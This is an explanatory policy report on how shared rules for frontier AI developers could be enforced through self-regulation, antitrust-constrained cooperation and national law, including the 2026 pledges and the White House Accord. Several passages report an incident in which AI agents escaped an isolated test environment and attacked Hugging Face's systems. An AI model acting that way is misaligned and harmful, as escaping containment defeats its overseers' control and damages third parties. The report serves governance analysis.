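# Enforcing Shared Rules Among Many AI Developers: Self-Regulation, National Law and International Inspection

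## What the shared rules are and what it means to enforce them

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and governments have agreed on a growing set of shared rules for developing advanced AI models. Signatories promise, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect them from theft and, in some cases, to stop work on a model whose risks they cannot control. Most of the rules are voluntary. A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and a frontier developer is one whose models are at or near the most capable of their time. The rules are meant mainly for frontier developers, though many other companies have signed them.

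People disagree about what makes developers keep shared rules, and whether it will still work as the number of developers grows. Some think reputation and reciprocity are enough, because customers, staff and rivals notice who breaks a rule, and each company complies on condition that the others do. On this view, the industry can set and police its own rules. Others think states have to enforce the rules by law on the developers in their territory. A third group wants a treaty with an international inspection body, because developers compete across borders and national law applies only within them. People use the word "enforcement" for several different activities, so it helps to distinguish these before comparing the positions.

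### The parts of enforcement

Suppose developers agree to a rule against releasing a model before an outside expert has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. Monitoring means checking whether developers follow the rule, for instance by reading test reports or placing an assessor inside the company. A finding is the judgement that a particular developer released a particular model without the test. The penalty is what the developer then suffers, which might be a fine, the loss of its chip supply, or only bad press.

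Any of these can be missing while the others work. For example, outside researchers may notice that a test report was never published, even though nobody has the authority to declare a breach. Different bodies can also do different parts of the work. In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites and reports breaches, while the United Nations Security Council has the power to impose binding sanctions.

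Writers on AI agreements separate rules, checking and enforcement in slightly different ways. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an international agreement into three parts: the rules; an institution that enforces them, settles disputes and penalises violations; and the technical mechanisms for checking and enforcing compliance, such as inspections and the tracking of AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" for checking that all parties follow the agreed rules, which includes monitoring and much of the work of determining whether a party has broken them. It also considers parties that refuse to cooperate. Refusal can be presumed to indicate a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make refusal itself a breach. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid being found in violation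 by refusing to admit inspectors.

Some proposed devices would combine monitoring with enforcement. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey include kill switches for AI chips, which would let an authority halt a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues advise caution with monitoring tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. They add that, however good the tools are, an inspector may confirm that a developer stayed below a set number of training operations, yet that number may be the wrong limit for the danger that worried the parties.

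### Five sets of rules

The main shared rules are in five documents. Only the EU's code is tied to binding law.

| Rules | Date | Signatories | Legal status | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 16 | Voluntary | The companies, with some testing by independent experts | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 20 | Voluntary | The companies; outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate" | None |
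| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | 17 at first signing | Voluntary | No named body | None |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | Signing is voluntary; the duties behind the code are law | The European Commission's AI Office | None for leaving the code; fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | 6 | Voluntary | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company | None |

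AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the commitments, contains eight promises. They include security testing before release, labelling AI-generated content and using AI to address society's "greatest challenges". Several are too vague for anyone to say what would count as breaking them. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials called the commitments a bridge to government action.

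The Seoul commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, are more exact. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text in eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories agree to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I). They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated (II), explain how they will keep risks within them (III), and set out what they will do if a model reaches the thresholds (IV). Paragraph IV also contains the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. Companies also commit to keep improving these methods (V), assign internal responsibility and resources (VI), tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments (VII),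 and explain what part outsiders play in checking this (VIII). Before the next summit, in France, each company was to publish a safety framework setting out its thresholds and procedures.

Much of this requires companies to write their own rules. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so two signatories can both comply while tolerating different levels of danger. The resulting policies differ. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve company policies that existed in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

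Under the Seoul text, companies mostly monitor themselves. They may withhold information from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, though they should share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. They may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. A closing note says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but no one outside the company has the job of deciding whether it has. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who was then leading an international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

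China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released its own commitments that December. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes them as closely mirroring the Seoul ones. That description fits the promises on risk assessment, testing before release and transparency about a model's limits. It fits less well on the hardest commitment, which is to stop developing or deploying a model that is too risky. The six commitments in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) include a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but no promise to stop if a model exceeds them. The signatories call the document industry self-regulation and place themselves under "the oversight of all stakeholders", without saying who those stakeholders are.

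The EU code works differently because it is backed by a law, the AI Act, which places duties on every provider of general-purpose AI models in the EU market, whether or not the provider signs the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets those duties, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

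Six companies signed the most recent document, the White House Accord, on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though its text leaves open the possibility of writing it into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

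### Why a developer might break a rule it favours

Most developers would presumably rather everyone tested carefully than nobody did, but each can gain by testing less than the others. A developer that skips a month of testing can release its model a month earlier and win customers from its rivals, while the added risk falls largely on other people. If many developers do the same, they lose that advantage but still create the added risk. Breaking a shared rule, openly or in secret, while others keep it is called defection.

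Baker and colleagues argue that competition gives even well-meaning developers a reason to neglect harms that fall on others, and that malicious ones may care little about a rule that nobody enforces. One developer's restraint may also add very little safety. If a poorly secured system would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, one careless developer is enough to create the danger, and the careful ones have fallen behind without preventing it. Governments face similar pressure from each other. Baker and colleagues observed that in 2025 lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from more ambitious regulation to avoid losing ground to the other country.

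Some developers break a shared rule because they expect to profit. Others would willingly keep it but suspect that their rivals have already broken it, and do not want to be the last to comply. Good monitoring can reassure the second group even without penalties, but it does much less to deter the first, which must expect a penalty. How well self-regulation can work therefore depends partly on which motive is more common. Developers' public statements are poor evidence of this, because a company that breaks a rule for profit has good reason to say it was afraid of its rivals.

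Companies are also more tempted to break some rules than others. Most would guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to some extent even without a rule, because doing so protects their own property. Halting a nearly finished model, however, could lose a company its place in the market. A good record of guarding weights is therefore weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to halt a model.

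### How many parties there are

The simplest measure of how many parties there are is the number of signatories. Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight more followed that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to Reuters' *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, but Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer among them, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) regarded as a substantial limitation. Four more companies joined the Seoul signatories in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

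Many companies appear on more than one list. If each company is counted once, the total rose from 7 in July 2023 to 23 a year later and 53 in September 2026. But not every list has grown. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign the EU code in August 2025, while the Commission's list showed 21 full signatories in September 2026. The Commission does not explain the difference on that list, and it warns that some signatures take time to appear, so the drop does not by itself show that companies withdrew.

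No company has accepted all five sets of rules, and only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have accepted all four from outside China. Meta declined the EU code. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign the Accord. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only companies that have accepted both the Chinese rules and at least one other set. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have made promises to a Chinese industry body but not alongside their American competitors.

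The figure of 53 overstates how many developers could do serious damage by defecting, because it includes Adobe and Salesforce, which are mainly software companies, and China Mobile, a telephone operator. METR's twelve published policies give a lower count, and the Accord's six signatories a lower one still. All three figures also undercount, because they leave out holdouts, the developers that never join.

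A count based on compute, the computing power used to train or run models, avoids that problem because it does not depend on anyone's consent. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Counting the models above such a threshold gives the number of models, not companies, so a company with five large models is counted five times. The count also tends to rise over time, because chips become cheaper while the threshold stays fixed. It can still miss dangerous models, since better training methods may make a model below the threshold as capable as older ones above it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more actors become able to violate an agreement.

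Chip ownership gives a rough idea of who those actors might be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to specific companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and nearly 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures measure capacity and are little evidence of intentions, because most owners of a few thousand chips will never train a frontier model.

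The number of parties also depends on how closely the followers trail the leaders. Analysts measure this lag as the months between a leading model and the first equally capable model from a Chinese developer, or from a developer that releases open weights, which anyone may download and run. The lag varies with the test of ability and with whether the leader is compared with the best follower or the average one. If only the leaders follow a rule, it can keep a new ability out of the world for roughly the length of the lag, until a developer that doesn't follow the rule reaches the same ability.

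## The case for reputation, reciprocity and industry self-regulation

Those who rely on reputation and reciprocity to enforce shared rules expect a careless company to have more trouble hiring, lose customers who need dependable software and get bad press. They also expect its rivals to stop restraining themselves in response. Few people think these pressures are enough on their own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the position's main advocates, also wants legislation. In a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

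### When cooperation pays

An early version of the argument comes from three researchers then at OpenAI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the same competitive pressure to skimp on safety, which they call a collective action problem, and list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- developers trust each other;
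- they gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a developer that cooperates alone loses little;
- a developer that exploits the others' cooperation gains little;
- everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates.

An invented example shows how these conditions interact. Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend a month on safety tests. The numbers below show what one of them earns.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
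|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 4 |
| Developer skips, at no cost to its reputation | 13 | 6 |
| Developer skips, and loses 5 in staff and customers if it is the only one | 8 | 6 |

Without a reputational penalty, a developer earns more by skipping testing whatever its rival does, so both skip and each earns 6 instead of 10. With the penalty, a developer earns more by testing if its rival tests and by skipping if its rival skips. It should therefore test if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. If the penalty for skipping alone were 9 instead of 5, anything above 25% would be enough. So reputation can replace a regulator's fine in this example, but only if a company loses more from the penalty than it gains by skipping, and only among developers that trust each other to some degree.

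Askell and colleagues suggest that companies can make cooperation more likely by correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of their work to oversight, and strengthening the incentives to meet safety standards. Companies may also be less tempted to cheat than people assume. The temptation depends on how much a company gains by being first, and Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants to a market often do better. They add that AI development may be a race without a finish line, in which case a company that cheats this year will face the same rivals, customers and recruits next year.

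The paper makes a more cautious case than some later advocates do. Its authors assume, as a worst case they don't find plausible, that companies care only about profit, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it come true. But they count liability law and regulation among the usual reasons companies make safe products, and they doubt that existing incentives are strong enough for AI.

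### How the pressure reaches a developer

Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy relies on these pressures. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company shows by example that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces to induce them in the rest of the industry". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, its practices attract talented people whom rivals also want, and its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry.

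Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates say this. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports a blunter version from a 2024 conference, where he said that after five such messages the rival "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

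This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and understand the work better than most outsiders. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, in which he names no rival or practice. A post on thezvi favors the method but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much X mattered to them to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Money also makes it harder to tell why people join. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at Anthropic's IPO price in November 2026. Recruits may care about safety and also want shares, so a rival that copies X without matching the shares may hire no better than before.

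Customers can punish a careless developer only if they can recognise one. Askell and colleagues explain that markets reward safety when buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, because buyers then avoid dangerous products or pay less for them. AI buyers mostly lack this knowledge, since they cannot inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software. Even if they could, many of the harms that frontier developers' rules address, such as help with biological weapons, would fall mostly on people who are not the developer's customers. Customers are therefore likely to push harder for reliable products than for protection against catastrophes.

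Investors became more important when Anthropic sold shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay in a personal newsletter, the company disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights better against theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The essay's author is otherwise sceptical of the company, but believes that some delay did happen because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on 30 November, when a delay of at least six weeks made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to say what investors thought of the delay. The prospectus also presents safety measures as a risk to revenue, and shareholders could respond by pressing for fewer of them.

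Insurers could in principle add to the pressure. A company that insures a developer against lawsuits has reason to ask for test results, and to charge more or refuse cover if they are poor. The strength of that incentive depends on how much courts would make the developer pay. When Askell and colleagues wrote, it was unclear who would be liable when autonomous systems harmed the public. If developers seldom have to pay for such harm, insurers have little reason to care about the developers' precautions.

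The press carries information to all of these groups, and Amodei mentions it alongside customers as a source of similar pressure. Newspapers can easily report a public pledge or an attack by runaway software, but it is harder for them to report that a company quietly dropped a test unless an employee or an outside assessor tells them.

Reciprocity, in which rivals match a company's promise or withdraw their own, depends on how the first company words its promise. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one of them never would. A company that acts first and invites others to follow avoids that problem, though it alone is at a disadvantage if nobody does. Amodei's race to the top works this way. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but Amodei admits that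 staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. If, as thezvi argues, even Anthropic's precautions are far from adequate, bringing other companies up to its level may not be worth the acceleration.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

The best example so far of developers responding to each other came in the autumn of 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them in July, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

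On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the July incident. He argued that a more capable group of agents, similarly out of control, could do catastrophic damage, and that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

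Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, who would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

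Other AI leaders responded within hours when Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

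OpenAI went on to match the evaluator commitment, although according to thezvi neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised. In the statements Berkowitz quotes, Musk and Hassabis endorse the idea but don't commit their companies to anything specific. Admitting evaluators also demands much less of a company than slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour.

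Reputation and reciprocity were probably not the companies' only motives that day. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and some legislators wanted to act at once. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose. If so, the companies were partly responding to the threat of law, and they might promise less once the threat passed.

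Seventeen days later six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its text, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
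2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Many industries use the same arrangement to manage risk. According to the National Law Review's analysis, the board committee matters because a company may have huge financial reasons to release a model despite unresolved dangers. The auditor's findings go to the committee's directors, who oversee the managers who want to release the model. But companies choose and pay their own auditors, the accord sets no standard for an auditor's independence, and nobody has to publish the results. Customers, recruits and investors can only react to what they hear about, so private audits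 weaken the pressures that the case for self-regulation depends on.

The accord's wording is weak too. The companies write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that President Donald Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

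OpenAI addressed the missing standards on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable "superintelligence becomes relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles: the limits should move as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before it passes each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, common standards of this kind would also help keep developers from falling behind because they are careful.

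OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ, and has decided to publish its own progress on this measure although the figures are commercially sensitive.

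A shared measure of progress, such as perplexity, would help make reciprocity workable. A developer cannot match its rivals' restraint, or respond to their lack of it, without knowing how far they have got. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports. To compare perplexity figures, companies would first have to agree on a common test, because perplexity depends on the text a model has to predict and on how the software divides that text into pieces. Someone would also have to check that companies reported their figures honestly.

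### Speed, expertise and flexibility

Supporters of self-regulation say that it can start sooner than law. Replying to Amodei, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. A company can admit an evaluator as soon as its managers decide to. The autumn pledges show that companies can promise quickly, but the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

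Companies also know their technology better than officials do. The National Law Review argues that a detailed government rule may be out of date soon after it takes effect, while a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests would probably last longer. This is a stronger argument for flexible rules than for voluntary ones, because a legislature could require audits and let companies and their auditors choose the technical methods.

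The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, makes a fuller case for voluntary audits. It argues that audits can find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is harmed, and that companies can choose an expert auditor without waiting for a government to license one. If something does go wrong, the audit record helps courts and the public tell recklessness from a true accident or a danger nobody had foreseen.

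The institute also answers the complaint that the accord has no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer publicly promises an independent audit and then skips it, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive and take the company to court. The company would still decide what to promise.

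How well this would work depends on the wording of the promise. The FTC could readily act against a company that falsely said an auditor had examined its model. It would be much harder to show that a company lied about believing that companies should have "robust" controls. Developers might respond to the threat of prosecution by promising less, or by promising it more vaguely. FTC enforcement would also do little about a new developer that never signed the accord. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that would take time and lawsuits.

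The institute acknowledges that nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or what the government may do to a company that fails. It fears that officials could use this lack of clear rules to punish companies they dislike. And if a federal agency has to punish companies for breaking their promises, the state is enforcing the rule, even though companies wrote it.

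### When cooperation breaks antitrust law

The main legal objection is that companies which agree to hold back are doing what antitrust law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American law on agreements between competitors, forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts apply it in two ways. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. For others, they follow the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint slowdown could fall into the stricter category, because the companies would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they otherwise would. If a court put it there, the slowdown would probably be illegal even if the companies agreed to it for safety reasons.

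Safety may not count for much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead to low bids and unsafe structures. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may bar courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

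Joint punishment is also risky. If several developers agreed to stop supplying or dealing with a company that broke a safety rule, they would be organising a boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of clothing manufacturers that had policed its industry this way, by refusing to sell to shops that stocked copied designs. This limits self-regulation considerably, because competitors cannot safely agree to avoid a careless developer, although individual recruits, customers and investors may still choose to do so.

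On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, Fortune reports. They asked to represent other paying users across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer said it was dangerous to leave AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

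SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision keeps SpaceXAI in the case with the other companies but does not settle whether there was an agreement or whether it was illegal. The companies could argue that each chief executive was only stating an opinion.

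Amodei had foreseen some of this and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Fortune reports. Antitrust officials were mostly unenthusiastic, according to the legal analysis in Mondaq. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect today's leaders from new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing laws covered dangerous products and made no exception for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that existing law left room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

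Many of these critics accept that narrower cooperation is already lawful. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division before Woodward, said that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. In a 2014 policy statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. AI developers could probably share information about incidents, misuse and weaknesses in their models on the same basis. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A company may decide on its own to slow down, but an agreement to slow down together, which Amodei's second step would require, carries more antitrust risk.

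The mildest way to give companies more certainty is guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or reviews a particular plan in advance. A safe harbour protects conduct that meets set conditions, and a full exemption, which only Congress can create, takes the conduct outside the law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, already gives partial protection by reducing the antitrust risk of joint research. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed a new exemption but welcomed guidance. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition.

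Guidance would make it easier for developers to share warnings and test models together. It would help less with a joint slowdown, because it only describes how an agency intends to use its own powers. Judges may find it persuasive, but subscribers could still sue.

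## The case for enforcement by individual states

A government can compel developers that never agreed to the rules, which their competitors cannot do. It can also slow the whole industry while avoiding most of the antitrust risk of a private slowdown, because companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with each other. Supporters of this approach add that only a few states need to act. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. American companies design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and one Dutch company supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines. Most developers also want customers in America and Europe. On this view, a few governments could bind most of the industry under their own laws and pressure the rest, without a treaty.

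### Amodei's proposal for a federal law

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the White House Accord, but he does not want to rely on it. On 30 November he wrote that the "defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public, even if most of the others were careful (quoted in Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Buying from a careful company would not protect anyone from a disease that someone spread with the help of another company's model.

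He proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
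3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could be government staff or licensed outsiders.
4. A newly trained model with much greater abilities could not help to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and block any model that passed a threshold without them.

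Mandatory testing would let the government stop a model that looked dangerous, and the capability thresholds would let it stop one too powerful for its safeguards, even if nobody had shown that it was about to do harm. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that sets out the plan in detail, Amodei prefers the thresholds to a cap on compute and names CAISSI, a federal AI safety body, as a possible regulator. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he gives no figures for the thresholds. A cap on compute would be easier to apply, since an inspector can count operations more easily than measure abilities, but it would not distinguish a well-protected model from a badly protected one.

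Amodei has called for stronger regulation each time he has written about it. He explains that Anthropic supported only disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed them. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse a model's release. In November he proposed extending that power to training and internal use. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests why the extension matters. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a law that applied only at release would have come too late.

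Some rules, such as the waiting period, put a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors follow them too. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days by itself could lose most of its lead. If they all waited, their order would stay roughly the same.

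Some safety researchers think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that the waiting periods were too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that approving models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies would then carry on much as before, but with government approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Officials enforcing a ban would still face the problem of measurement, because they would have to decide which models counted as superintelligent.

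Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. The newsletter complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it actually follows. Embedded evaluators could help because they would see what the company does as well as what it files.

Congress has passed none of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

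### Powers that governments already have

The European Union has the broadest powers over frontier models. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

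Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion is considering skipping a required test. The largest fine it could face is €1.5 billion. If it thinks it has an even chance of being caught, the expected fine is €750 million, or about five or six days of turnover. A company that cared only about money would skip the test if doing so gained it more than that. Losing the European market for several months would cost it far more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent, if companies believe the Commission would use it.

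American states have weaker powers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law does not require an independent audit. Developers must explain how they use outside assessors, but they can decide how much to use them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount the company in the example above would earn in about ten minutes.

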